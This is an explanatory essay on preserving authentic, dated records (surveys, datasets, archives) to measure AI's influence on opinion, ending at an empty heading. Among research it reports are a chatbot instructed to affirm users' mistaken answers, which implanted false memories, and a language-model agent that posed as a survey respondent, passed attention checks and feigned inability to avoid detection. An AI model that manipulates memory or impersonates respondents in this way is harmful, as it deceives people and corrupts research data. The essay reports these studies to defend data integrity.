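# Keeping trustworthy records of the past for judging the influence of AI

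## Why AI's influence must be judged against independent records

An independent record of the past is a document, recording or dataset whose contents do not depend on the systems it is later used to judge. Historians, courts and auditors have long relied on such records. They now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because AI systems write, select and summarise much of what people read, and finding out how those systems have changed people's beliefs requires knowing what people believed before. The most familiar of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce new text. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chatbot of this kind to reach a mass public, in late 2022.

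Suppose that in 2031 an official at an energy ministry has to find out whether chatbots have shifted public opinion on nuclear power since 2021. The official asks an AI assistant what people thought in 2021, and it says that opinion was divided, with a slight majority in favour, much as today. Several articles online agree, but language models wrote those too, partly by drawing on one another's output. The firm that ran the main poll of 2021 has closed, and its website is gone. Colleagues who were adults at the time remember thinking roughly what they think now. All of these sources may be right, but the official cannot tell, because each could have been altered over those ten years by the influence the official is trying to measure. The official could check them against the original survey file, if it had been kept with proof that it dates from 2021.

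### Terms

A record is a document, recording or dataset that someone made or received in the course of an activity and kept as evidence of it. The survey file is a record because the firm produced it by polling people and kept it to show what they had answered. A record is authentic if it is what it is presented as and nobody has tampered with it. Its reliability is how far it can be trusted as a statement of fact, which depends on who made it and how. A genuine file from a poll that reached only people with landline telephones is authentic but not very reliable. An accurate table that somebody compiled in 2029 and passed off as the 2021 original is not authentic.

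A record has integrity if everything that matters to its meaning is complete and unaltered. A survey can keep its integrity when it is copied into a newer file format, but it loses it if the wording of the questions is lost, because "55 per cent agreed" means little without the statement people agreed with. A record's provenance is the history of where it came from, how it has changed and who has held it. A baseline is a dated record of beliefs, judgments or language that researchers compare with later ones.

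Three technical devices help people check such things. One is a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if any part of the file changes. If the polling firm had printed the hash of its data in a newspaper in 2021, anyone holding a copy of the data in 2031 could recalculate the hash and see whether it matches the printed one. The hash does not show who made the file.

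A digital signature fills that gap with a code that shows the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file. The signer's software computes the code from the secret key and the file's hash, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer shares freely.

The public key alone, however, does not identify its owner. A certificate is a statement, signed by an organisation that others trust, that a given public key belongs to a named person or body. A forger can make a key and claim it belongs to the polling firm, but should not be able to get a certificate in the firm's name. Neither the signature nor the certificate shows that the poll was any good, since a firm can also sign bad data.

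### The argument

The case for independent records has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Detecting a change requires a point of comparison.
2. That point of comparison must not depend on the systems under judgment.
3. Human memory and present-day sources do not meet this condition.
4. Judging AI's influence therefore takes dated records that outsiders can check.

Judging AI's influence requires a comparison almost by definition, but the comparison does not have to come from the past. In a randomised experiment, researchers use chance to decide who talks to a chatbot, then estimate the chatbot's effect from the difference between the two groups' later opinions. Researchers on persuasion use this design, and it needs no survey from 2021. Random assignment also isolates the chatbot's effect, which an archive cannot do by itself. Wars, prices and elections also move opinion, so a shift between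 2021 and 2031 would not be enough to show that chatbots were responsible.

A controlled experiment cannot measure AI's full influence on opinion once no unexposed group remains. A volunteer in 2031 who has never opened a chatbot will still have read articles that a model drafted and talked with friends who use one. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that by mid-2025 language models had written all or part of about 35 per cent of newly published websites. If this background exposure has moved everyone's opinion by an amount *b*, and a conversation in the laboratory moves the treated group by a further *t*, the difference between the treated and untreated groups is only *t*, however large *b* is. Comparing heavy users with people who avoid AI does not recover *b* either, since the two groups probably differ in other ways. An experiment in 2031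 can still measure the effect of one more conversation, but measuring how far the whole population has moved requires knowing what people thought before the exposure.

An assistant that reconstructs past public opinion from later text may skew its estimate towards present opinion, and so understate how much opinion has changed. Suppose that 40 per cent of the public supported nuclear power in 2021 and 55 per cent do in 2031, a real shift of 15 points. If the assistant's estimate for 2021 moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the 2031 figure, it will be 40 + 15*w* per cent, and the apparent shift will be 15(1 − *w*) points. An official who relies on the assistant would see a shift of 6 points if *w* is 0.6, and no shift if *w* is 1. The official cannot work out *w* from the assistant's answer, and so needs an independent record of 2021 opinion to check it.

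Errors of this kind would matter less if they came from many unconnected sources, since some would cancel out. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) argues, however, that most people who use language models use one of a very few, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to those models could push the beliefs of a whole population in one direction. The paper is conceptual and does not measure any such shift. But if a few models both influence people and supply the account of what came before that influence, their errors will tend to be correlated.

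The contents of the baseline have to be independent, but it seems that the means of finding it need not be. If an AI assistant leads the official to the 2021 survey file, where the official can verify the hash and read the answers, it has not damaged the comparison. Researchers could correct reconstructions of 2021 if they knew that these slide by 60 per cent. But to estimate that figure, they would need original records for at least some topics, and they would have to assume that it applies to the rest.

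Present-day sources fail the condition, as the official's search showed. An article written in 2031 about opinion in 2021 may be accurate, but readers can confirm that only by checking the older material behind it. A new survey does not help much, because people answering it in 2031 can only report what they think that year or what they remember having thought in 2021. A further problem is that chatbots can now fill in questionnaires.

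### What people remember of their own opinions

Memory may be a less independent source than it first appears, even though no company runs it. Psychologists and political scientists have tested it by asking people for an opinion, then later asking for their current opinion and what they said the first time.

In a 1973 experiment, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students about busing, which meant transporting pupils to schools outside their neighbourhood to achieve racial integration. The students later returned for discussions in small groups whose members shared the same view. Each group also included a confederate of the experimenters who argued strongly for the opposite side, and the students tended to move towards the confederate's position. As Wolfe and Williams (2018) summarise the result in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, the students' recollections of their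 first answers were closer to their new attitudes than to the answers they had given. The psychologist Jeremy Dean adds in *Our Secret Attitude Changes* that students who had favoured busing recalled having opposed it, while a control group that took no part in the discussions remembered its earlier answers correctly. Ordinary forgetting therefore does not explain the error. The students also said that the discussion had not significantly changed their views and, if anything, had confirmed them.

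Surveys of adults point the same way over longer periods. Markus (1986), in *Stability and change in political attitudes*, used a panel study, a survey that returns to the same people, in which parents and their children gave their positions on matters such as welfare spending and equality for women in 1973 and again in 1982. In 1982 they also tried to recall their answers of 1973. Their positions had in fact been fairly stable, but they still overestimated the stability, according to the review of this research by Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001), in *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?*

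The same review gives starker figures from work by Niemi, Katz and Newman on party loyalty in the United States. Between 1972 and 1976, about 22 per cent of a national panel changed the party they identified with. Of those who had changed, 91 per cent reported that they had not, while 96 per cent of those who had not changed correctly said so. These figures imply that a researcher with only the 1976 recollections would have found about 5 per cent of people changing party instead of 22 per cent, and that more than half of those apparent changers would not have changed at all. Recall was very inaccurate for the people who had changed, which makes it a poor way to detect change.

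Lowenthal and Loewenstein found the tendency over a much shorter interval. They interviewed 219 registered voters in Pennsylvania in August 1996, during the presidential campaign, and interviewed 163 of them again in October. The voters tended to underestimate how much their views on the issues and candidates would change over the two months and, afterwards, how much they had changed.

The two experiments by Wolfe and Williams allow a rough estimate of how much change memory hides. Early in a semester, they asked psychology students to rate whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, on a scale from 1 to 9, and invited those with firm views on either side to take part. Six to eleven weeks later, the students read a text of about 1,900 words that presented the research from one side only. They then gave their current belief and, on a separate sheet, tried to reproduce their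 original answer. The first experiment had 128 students and the second 117. In the averages below, the researchers reversed the scores of students who had believed in spanking, so for every student a low number means holding the original view firmly and 5 means being unsure.

| Experiment and text | Original belief | Belief after reading | Original belief as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, text against the student's view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
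| First, text in line with it | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, text against the student's view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, text in line with it | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read the opposing text moved by 1.79 points in the first experiment and 1.74 in the second. If the researchers had relied on students' recall instead of their original answers, they would have measured a shift of 0.44 points both times. They would have missed about three quarters of the change, which is a *w* of about 0.75 in the notation above. Part of that may be an artefact, because people picked for extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, whatever they have read in between. Subtracting the movement among students who read a text in line with their views lowers *w* to between 0.6 and 0.7.

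These students were young and most probably had no children, and the researchers chose the topic partly because such students would not have strong views on it. Someone who has campaigned against nuclear power for twenty years will presumably remember doing so. But many of the opinions a government might want to track are loosely held, and those seem the most likely to change.

People misremember their past attitudes in ways that are hard to predict and therefore hard to correct. The usual explanation comes from the psychologist Michael Ross, who proposed in 1989 that people reconstruct an old attitude rather than retrieve it. They start from what they think today and adjust it by their own theory of how much people like them change. They usually assume that they change little, so they remember their old views as closer to their current ones than they were. But many people also believe that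 everyone grows more conservative with age, which leads older people to remember being more progressive in their youth than they were. In the data that Markus used, parents thought that their views had changed more than their children thought theirs had, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they had actually changed. The error can thus run in either direction, depending on the topic and on who is remembering, and only the original answers can show which.

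Asking people whether a chatbot changed their mind does not solve the problem. The students in the busing experiment had just changed their minds and denied having done so. Guingrich and colleagues use the term "belief offloading" for cases in which a person adopts a belief because of an AI system's output, acts on it, and keeps it until it has merged with their other beliefs. Under their definition, this can happen while the person still feels they reached the view alone.

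### False memories from chatbots and edited images

The experiments described so far used people or printed texts to persuade participants. Two studies from 2024, by overlapping teams that included the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus, tested whether AI systems can alter people's memories of events they have just seen.

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery. A control group went straight to the memory test. The other participants first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Some participants answered in an online form, some through a chatbot that followed a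 fixed script, and the rest through a chatbot running on a language model instructed to agree with each answer and elaborate on it. If a participant accepted that there had been a car, the language-model chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle.

In the test that followed, the control group had false memories on 10.8 per cent of the five critical points. The figure was 21.6 per cent after the form, 26.8 per cent after the scripted chatbot and 36.4 per cent after the chatbot that agreed. These are shares of the misleading questions, not of the participants. Both chatbots asked the same questions, so the generated replies account for the rise from 26.8 to 36.4 per cent. The leading questions had already raised the rate considerably, as they have in eyewitness experiments since the 1970s.

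A week later the rate for the agreeing chatbot had hardly changed, at 36.8 per cent, but the control group's had risen to 20.4 per cent. The chatbot's rate was now less than twice the control group's, down from more than three times. Its users were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was.

In the second study, *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked through 24 photographs for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then saw a second set of images. One group saw the same photographs again. Another saw a set in which the researchers had altered half of the photographs with AI tools, for instance by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. Two more groups saw five-second AI-generated videos made from either the original photographs or the altered set. Everyone then answered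 questions about the original photographs.

People who saw the unaltered photographs twice, as a control, answered wrongly 18.9 per cent of the time. The error rate was 23.7 per cent for videos of the original pictures, 31.4 per cent for edited pictures and 38.7 per cent for videos of edited pictures, about double the control figure. The effect occurred even though participants knew that they were looking at "filtered" versions and the second set was labelled as AI-enhanced, though the label did not specify what had changed.

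Neither experiment asked about opinions. Participants had no stake in the robbery or the photographs and had seen them only briefly, and in the first study the researchers had told the chatbot to reinforce mistakes. The results show that AI systems can corrupt memory of recent events under conditions that favour it, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. Concluding that people persuaded by a chatbot will also misremember their earlier opinions requires combining these studies with the older work on attitudes. That inference is fairly safe, because Ross's explanation doesn't depend on who or what did the persuading, and Wolfe and Williams found the effect using only a printed text.

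### Degrees of independence

Records from before late 2022, an obvious place to look for the dated records we need, already reflect the influence of algorithms. By 2021, many people had for years got their news and entertainment through recommendation algorithms, programs that choose which posts and videos to show each user, often by predicting what will hold their attention. Even a perfectly kept survey from 2021 therefore records opinions that these programs had helped form. Hardly any recent record would count as independent if independence required freedom from all algorithmic influence.

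The objection is sound. Independence is a matter of degree, and it depends on the question being asked. The energy official wants to know what effect chatbots have had since 2021, so the effects of recommendation algorithms up to 2021 belong in the baseline, like those of television. A historian who wants to know how algorithmic feeds changed opinion needs a baseline from before the feeds, perhaps the early 2000s. But recommendation algorithms kept changing after 2021, so any difference between the official's two surveys will mix their later effects with those of chatbots. Separating these effects requires other evidence.

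A record's date alone doesn't show whether it is independent of AI. An interviewer's handwritten notes from 2027 can be better evidence of a person's views than a 2021 survey whose free-text answers someone tidied up with a language model in 2028. The official needs to check what had shaped the contents when the record was made, and who or what has been able to alter it since. The official can get a firm answer about later alteration if the polling firm published a hash in 2021 or several unconnected libraries took copies. But the official will have to use historical judgment to estimate what had already shaped the respondents' opinions by the day of the interview, based on whatever else survives from that year.

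## Choosing which judgments and events to keep

The official at the energy ministry can check only what somebody chose to keep years earlier, when that person didn't know what the question would be. Keeping everything is impractical. The kinds of record in the table below differ in what they can show about AI's influence, and most are much less useful without the material in the last column.

| Record | What it can later show | What to keep with it |
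|---|---|---|
| Repeated opinion survey | How far the public's answers to one question have moved | Exact wording and order of the questions, how the firm found respondents, each person's answers |
| Dated forecast | What someone expected before anyone knew the outcome, and how confidently | The stated probability and the rule for deciding whether the forecast came true |
| Court ruling | How a judge weighed evidence and justified the result | The filings, the transcript and any dissent |
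| Expert review | What specialists considered sound at the time | The work under review, including rejected work, and the criteria |
| Human-labelled dataset | How people classified particular texts or images | The instructions and each labeller's separate answer |
| Encyclopedia snapshot | What editors accepted as settled | The history of edits and the editors' discussions |
| News | What readers could have learned about an event, and when | The page as first published and any corrections |
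| Raw recording | What happened, before anyone summarised it | The unedited file, with time, place and device |
| Official statistics | Conditions that also move opinion, such as prices | The first published figures, later revisions and definitions |

The list includes events as well as judgments because survey files can show that support for nuclear power rose in 2026, but not that gas had been expensive the winter before.

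A judgment is more useful if the thing being judged is also kept. Suppose a research council keeps its reviewers' scores from 2021 together with the applications, including those it turned down. In 2031 it can give the same applications to new reviewers who have not seen the old scores, and check whether standards have drifted. This also works for labelled datasets, such as a collection of online comments that people sorted into abusive and harmless. It works less well for court cases, because the law will have changed.

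Repeated surveys come closest to what the official wants. *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) uses two long American series, the American National Election Studies, begun in 1948, and the General Social Survey, begun in 1972. Asked how their family's income compares with others', on a scale from 1 to 5, Americans averaged 2.92 in both 1972 and 2024. Their confidence in institutions changed much more. Fifty years ago, supporters of the two main parties differed only in their confidence in business and organised labour, but they now also differ over education, science and organised religion. These trends built up over decades, so a researcher whose records began in 2022 could easily blame chatbots for a much older division.

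Such a series is easy to damage. Druckman and colleagues point out that if a survey changes how it finds people, researchers cannot tell whether a later shift in the answers is real. The election studies added an online version in 2012 and the General Social Survey did so in 2021, but both still interview some people in person, so researchers can compare those answers with earlier in-person ones.

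### The late-2022 cut-off

Many people who collect material from before generative AI use late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as the cutoff, and compare the earlier material to steel made before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Steelmaking passes air through molten metal, and after that test the air carried radioactive particles. The traces are harmless in a bridge but interfere with sensitive radiation detectors, so physicists salvaged older steel, some of it from German warships scuttled at Scapa Flow after the First World War.

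Several people seem to have thought of the comparison independently. In *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel*, Rajiv Pant mentions the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald, who posted it within a week of ChatGPT's release, and John Graham-Cumming, a former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, who helped spread it. Graham-Cumming also keeps an online catalogue of sources from before machine-written text became common.

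The wordfreq dataset is a source of this kind. Robyn Speer built it from large amounts of text in many languages to show how often people use each word, but has since stopped updating it. She doubts that "anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language used by humans", according to Jason Koebler's *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down*. In her own statement, *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, she also says that she did not want to do anything that might benefit generative AI, and that people had come to associate bulk text collection with training it. The frozen dataset still works as a baseline. If a word is ten times as common on the web in 2031, a linguist can measure the increase but will need other evidence to tell whether people or programs are using it.

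The comparison with steel is imperfect. A Geiger counter measures radioactivity directly, but no instrument reliably detects machine authorship, as Pant notes. People also keep forming and expressing their own judgments after the cut-off. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* describes custom-made stainless steel and titanium that physicists can now use instead of metal salvaged from shipwrecks. The equivalent for opinions would be a new interview under controlled conditions.

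Late 2022 is not a sharp boundary either. Programs wrote some of the web's text before then, and Speer sets her cutoff a year earlier. The right date also depends on the kind of record. A face-to-face survey from spring 2023 is probably almost free of AI influence, since chatbots had been widely used for only months, but a collection of product reviews from the same spring may not be.

A collection that stopped at the cut-off would be no use for measuring what came afterwards. Mark Graham, who directs the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a collection of dated copies of web pages, favours documenting the AI era as well. The collection should also include the answers of AI systems, because companies keep replacing their models. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can test how it would have answered a user's question about nuclear power in 2026.

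### Dating a text without reading it

The Dendro dataset, from August 2026, applies a cut-off to individual texts. It covers 5,034 titles and abstracts from arXiv, a repository where scientists post their papers. The software behind it uses only the times when outside archives registered each text, not the prose itself. For each text, it produces a latest possible date, the number of independent organisations whose records support that date, and an estimated probability that a human wrote the text. Twenty copies in one archive count only once, because anyone able to falsify one could probably falsify the rest.

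A typical abstract dated February 2019 has an estimated 0.6 per cent chance of being machine-written, with a range of 0.4 to 15 per cent. The range is wide because arXiv is the only source of evidence for any text in the dataset. The dataset's makers calculate that adding evidence from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl, another large web archive, would bring the upper end below 5 per cent.

They label 2,500 of the texts "low-background", meaning that each existed before 2021 and that the lower end of its estimated probability of human authorship is at least 80 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent would have left none. The dates are much more reliable than the probabilities, which depend on an assumption about how common machine-written text was in each year and were deliberately published uncalibrated. Some dates are still imprecise. Several papers that went online in 2017, as their arXiv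 numbers show, are listed only as existing by February 2019, which is correct but doesn't establish that they existed in 2018.

Dating an old text is a good way to establish that no model wrote it, but knowing for certain when a 2025 abstract was written doesn't help determine how much of it a model wrote.

### How AI answers get into surveys

New judgments have to come from people, and paid online surveys, the cheapest way to collect them, have become harder to trust because a program can fill in the questionnaire without recording anyone's opinion. A respondent's own answer from 2027 is useful even if a chatbot helped form the opinion behind it, because the official wants to measure that influence.

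In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood (2025) showed how easily this can happen by building a program that takes surveys by itself. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini model with a prompt of about 500 words, an invented personal profile and a memory of its earlier answers. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions that test whether a respondent is reading carefully. Other checks set tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as writing code in FORTRAN. The program declined 97.7 per cent of those, as an ordinary respondent would. Each completed survey cost about 5 cents to produce, while a respondent is typically paid $1.50.

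Westwood also calculated that in seven very close national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,599 respondents on average, between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. For other questions, such as support for nuclear power, suppose that a share *c* of the answers comes from programs, and that *q* per cent of the programs' answers are in favour, compared with *p* per cent of the real ones. The survey is then off by *c*(*q* − *p*) percentage points. If *p* is 40, *q* is 70 and one answer in ten is fake, support appears to be 43 per cent. A larger sample does not reduce this error, because *c* stays the same.

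Westwood's experiment doesn't estimate how many such programs are actually taking surveys. To save time, most of its trials also skipped the part of the software that imitates a person's mouse and keyboard, which matters because typing is a good way to catch AI agents. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. The most effective test looked for unnatural typing and pasting. Together, the best five flagged every agent working from simple instructions and 2.4 per cent of the people.

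The researchers then applied the five tests to respondents on seven online platforms. They flagged 6.0 per cent on Prolific, 10.8 per cent on CloudResearch Connect, 19.6 per cent on the Qualtrics panel and 41.0 per cent in a sample from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. If honest people fail as often online as they did in person, and the tests catch every agent, the true shares of agents would be about 3.7 per cent on Prolific and 39.5 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

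Neither assumption is secure. People at home look things up and paste text, which can trigger the tests, and the samples were small, at 76 to 205 respondents per platform. The tests never caught an agent whose designer had seen them in advance. However, that agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in 8.2, and it cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment.

The flagged answers distorted a result. Respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, and the Mechanical Turk sample averaged 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the people surveyed in person. Without the flagged answers, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was not significantly different from the in-person result.

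A study funded by Prolific gives lower figures. It found probable machine text in fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and in about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and has not let outsiders test its detector. Zhang and colleagues published their data and measured how often they wrongly flagged real people, so their estimates deserve more weight. But both studies found Mechanical Turk by far the worst, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

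Some of the trouble has nothing to do with AI. The researcher Leib Litman found a worldwide trade in filling out surveys for money, and the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes his conclusion that many apparent bots are people abroad who speak little English. Small surveys shared through open links seem especially vulnerable. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one whose researchers expected about 60 responses and had received 32 after three weeks. The total jumped to 2,334 in the fourth week, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

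Real respondents who get help from a chatbot are harder to detect than agents. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34 per cent of participants on one large platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions, and that AI-generated answers were more alike than human ones. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. It is hard to see why so many people would need to do this to give their own opinion, although it doesn't prove that they used AI.

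Paid labelling has the same weakness, since it often draws on the same workers. Veselovsky and colleagues reported in 2023 that workers on Mechanical Turk were using language models to produce summaries that researchers wanted humans to write. Anyone keeping a dataset that people labelled after 2022 should therefore also keep evidence of how the labellers worked.

### Collecting human judgments now

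Researchers can avoid much of this by choosing the respondents themselves or watching them answer, at a price.

| Method | Cost | Protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview in person | Highest, because interviewers travel and many people refuse | The interviewer sees who is answering | People who refuse may think differently, and some of the rest soften their answers in front of a stranger |
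| Panel from randomly chosen addresses | High at the start, lower for each later survey | Nobody can enrol a thousand invented people | Members can still consult a chatbot at home |
| Supervised session in a room without phones | Moderate | Staff can watch the person and the screen | It reaches only people who are able and willing to come |

Refusals have become a serious problem for the first two methods. Druckman and colleagues report that between 1976 and 2024 the response rate fell from 75 to 45 per cent for the General Social Survey and from 70 to 33 per cent for the face-to-face election study. At 33 per cent, researchers have to approach about 4,500 people to interview 1,500.

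A low response rate does not bias a survey if the people who refuse hold the same views as those who answer. But if a third answer, and 50 per cent of them favour nuclear power compared with 44 per cent of those who refuse, the survey overstates support by 4 points. The election study missed the 2024 presidential vote by about 5.7 points, probably in part because Trump supporters were less willing to respond. Volunteer online samples predicted that vote at least as accurately, although random samples are usually more accurate on other questions.

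Supervised sessions work best for labelling and expert review, because these tasks do not need a cross-section of the public. A dozen radiologists can classify scans in a room without internet access, and the record will be good evidence of how those twelve judged the scans.

Westwood finds drawbacks in the cheaper technical fixes. An identity check can confirm that a real person started a survey but not who finished it, and it makes people less willing to answer questions on sensitive topics. Software that locks the screen is impractical on phones, which many respondents use.

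Whatever the method, researchers should save the answers before anyone cleans or summarises them, and record how often each respondent uses chatbots.

### Whose judgments nobody recorded

Even a well-run collection leaves people out. In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences enter history at four points: when people make sources, when archivists assemble them, when historians retrieve them to tell a story, and when a society decides which stories matter. If a farm worker living beside a reactor never receives a questionnaire, or an opponent of the reactor throws theirs away, their views are missing from the first stage, and better archiving later cannot recover them.

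Web archives also have gaps. Dendro's makers warn that archived text over-represents material that is English, institutional and long-lived. One project saves US government websites when presidential terms end, but its partners always miss some material however much they plan, Mark Graham admits in the Internet Archive's account of the project. Some gaps are deliberate. The New York Times has begun blocking the Archive's crawler, according to the EFF, a digital rights group.

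A collector's choices reflect what seemed important at the time, but adding a random sample can reduce this problem. A library that keeps the ten newspapers it considers most important could also keep three others drawn at random, giving later historians a chance to notice what the librarians overlooked. The library should also record what it looked for and failed to get, so that readers in 2031 don't mistake a gap in the collection for a lack of opinion.

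### Privacy of people in the records

Reaching people whom surveys usually miss can put them at risk, because a good record of someone's views can also be used against them. A respondent who criticised a government in 2021 may be living under a harsher one in 2041. Removing names is often not enough to protect people. If the file lists a 58-year-old reactor engineer in a town of 3,000 people, the neighbours can work out who that is. But if the archive deletes age, occupation and town, people using it can no longer check whether engineers changed their minds more than others did.

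A reasonable compromise is to publish a version with broad categories, such as "aged 50 to 64" and "technical occupation", and restrict the full file to researchers who agree to conditions. The archive can publish hashes of both versions on the same day. It should tell respondents before the interview how long it will keep their answers and who may see them.

If someone withdraws and asks the archive to delete their interview, the hash of the whole file will no longer match. Hashing each interview separately leaves the proof for the others intact. Before hashing, the archive should add a long random string to each interview and keep that string secret. Otherwise, an outsider could hash every plausible set of answers until one matched.

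### A choice on a small budget

Suppose that in 2027 the ministry's library has $30,000 to spend on helping whoever will have to judge, in 2031, how AI has affected opinion about nuclear power. The firm that ran the 2021 poll, using face-to-face interviews, is still in business. The prices here are invented.

The library spends the first $4,000 on the 2021 poll's data file, questionnaire and interviewer instructions, and on permission to keep them. It buys these first because it could not replace the file later if the polling firm closed. It then spends $18,000 on 150 interviews at $120 each, using the 2021 wording at randomly chosen addresses. If a third of people agree to be interviewed, interviewers will have to approach about 450. A sample of 150 has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it can detect a shift of 15 points but not one of 3.

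Another $3,000 pays for 20 long recorded conversations with people the survey would probably miss, such as residents of hostels and people who do not speak the national language. Every month, the library also asks the most popular chatbots the survey questions. It saves their answers, with the date and the model's name, and the encyclopedia articles on nuclear power. This costs $1,000 in total. The last $4,000 covers storage, timestamps and copies at other institutions. Other archives already keep court rulings and energy statistics, so the library only notes where they are and saves the price figures as first published.

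For the cost of the interviews, the library could have bought 6,000 online answers at $3 each, which would have cut the margin of error to just over 1 point. If one answer in ten were fake and the error were 3 points, as in the earlier example, the online survey might well be more accurate than the interviews. But the library would be guessing at both numbers, and the official could not go back to 2027 to check them. Volunteers may also differ from the public in ways nobody measured, and with a different method the results could not be reliably compared with those from 2021.

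The library should also ask a national institute to add two of the library's questions to a face-to-face survey already under way. That would probably give the library a larger sample for less money, and it could spend the savings on more of the long conversations.

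## How archivists test whether a record is authentic

When the ministry's library buys the 2021 survey file in 2027, it must check whether it is the file the polling firm produced and whether anyone has changed it since. Archivists can examine a record for signs that it does not fit its supposed time and author, and they can trace who has held it. Both methods are much older than computers and need some adjustment for digital files.

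Diplomatics is the study of documents' form and origin. Its name comes from the diplomas, or charters, that medieval rulers issued. Luciana Duranti's *Diplomatics* cites a definition that covers how documents are made, structured and transmitted, and how they relate to their creators and to the facts they record.

### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The most famous forgery exposed this way is the Donation of Constantine. In the text, the fourth-century Roman emperor Constantine recounts how Pope Sylvester I baptised him and cured his leprosy. He then gives Sylvester and his successors Rome, the rest of Italy and the western provinces. Almost everyone accepted the document from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it.

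Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, set out the case against the Donation of Constantine in 1440. Christopher Coleman translated his arguments into English in *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922). One argument concerns the document's vocabulary. In it, Constantine makes his decision together with "all our satraps", but satraps were governors in the Persian empire, and Valla had never read of a Roman one. He also knew from coins and inscriptions that Roman decrees named the Senate, or the Senate and the Roman people.

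The text also contradicts itself about dates. It places the gift within days of Constantine's baptism and lists Constantinople among the chief seats of the Church. But Constantine later says he will build a city bearing his name in the "province of Byzantia", so Constantinople did not yet exist. The text also calls Byzantium a province, though it was a town.

Valla also looked for traces of the grant elsewhere. The Romans had engraved their early laws on brass, yet nobody could produce a copy of this enormous grant in metal, marble or a book. The legend of Sylvester's life, which the Donation drew on, says that for a long time no senator would become a Christian, but in the Donation the Senate joins in honouring the Roman church almost at once.

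These arguments are not equally strong. Most ancient documents have disappeared, so the lack of a brass copy proves little. A defender could also blame a careless copyist for one wrong word. But it is hard to blame copyists when the decree treats the same city as already a seat of the Church and as still to be built, and its wording is wrong in several other ways.

Valla was hardly neutral, since he was secretary to Alfonso, king of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, who was in dispute with the pope over Italian territory. This did not matter much, because readers could check his arguments without trusting him. Nicholas of Cusa had examined some of the same questions about seven years earlier, and Coleman thinks he handled some of them better.

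The evidence that exposed the forgery also helped later scholars date it. Coleman lists the use of "satraps" for Roman officials among the features that point to eighth-century Italy. He considers the papal writing office under Paul I, pope from 757 to 767, the most probable source.

### Mabillon's comparisons

Valla had attacked a single document, but Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine monk, developed a general method after a dispute over his order's charters. According to History of Information's *Mabillon Founds the Formal Study of Palaeography and Diplomatics*, the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck proved in 1675 that a charter granting privileges to the Benedictines, supposedly issued by King Dagobert in 646, was a forgery. Mabillon spent several years studying charters and manuscripts, and published *De re diplomatica* in 1681.

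The book set out tests and described the form a genuine document should take in particular times and places. It also reproduced 200 originals, with arguments for their authenticity, as Heather MacNeil explains in *Contemporary Archival Diplomatics as a Method of Inquiry*. Papenbroeck publicly accepted his rival's system, according to New Advent, a Catholic reference site.

To test a charter in this way, a scholar gathers genuine charters from the same ruler's writing office and notes their handwriting, standard phrases, seals and way of giving the date. The scholar then looks for departures from that pattern in the doubtful charter. The library can similarly compare the survey file with other data files that the polling firm made in 2021, checking how each file numbers respondents and marks refusals, and which software produced it. A later part of *Diplomatics* treats software as a counterpart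 of handwriting, because it shapes a document's layout and gives clues to its origin. If the survey file came from a version of a program released in 2023, the software would be an anachronism, like the mention of Constantinople.

The method needs some documents that are known to be genuine. It also works badly against a forger inside the right office, who has access to the correct forms. Kastenhofer's *The logic of archival authenticity* discusses medieval "chancery forgeries" of this type, which are correct in every formal respect. A language model given the firm's other files could probably imitate their layout too. Even a document that passes every test may be false, and Mabillon conceded that nobody can certify authenticity absolutely.

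### Unbroken custody

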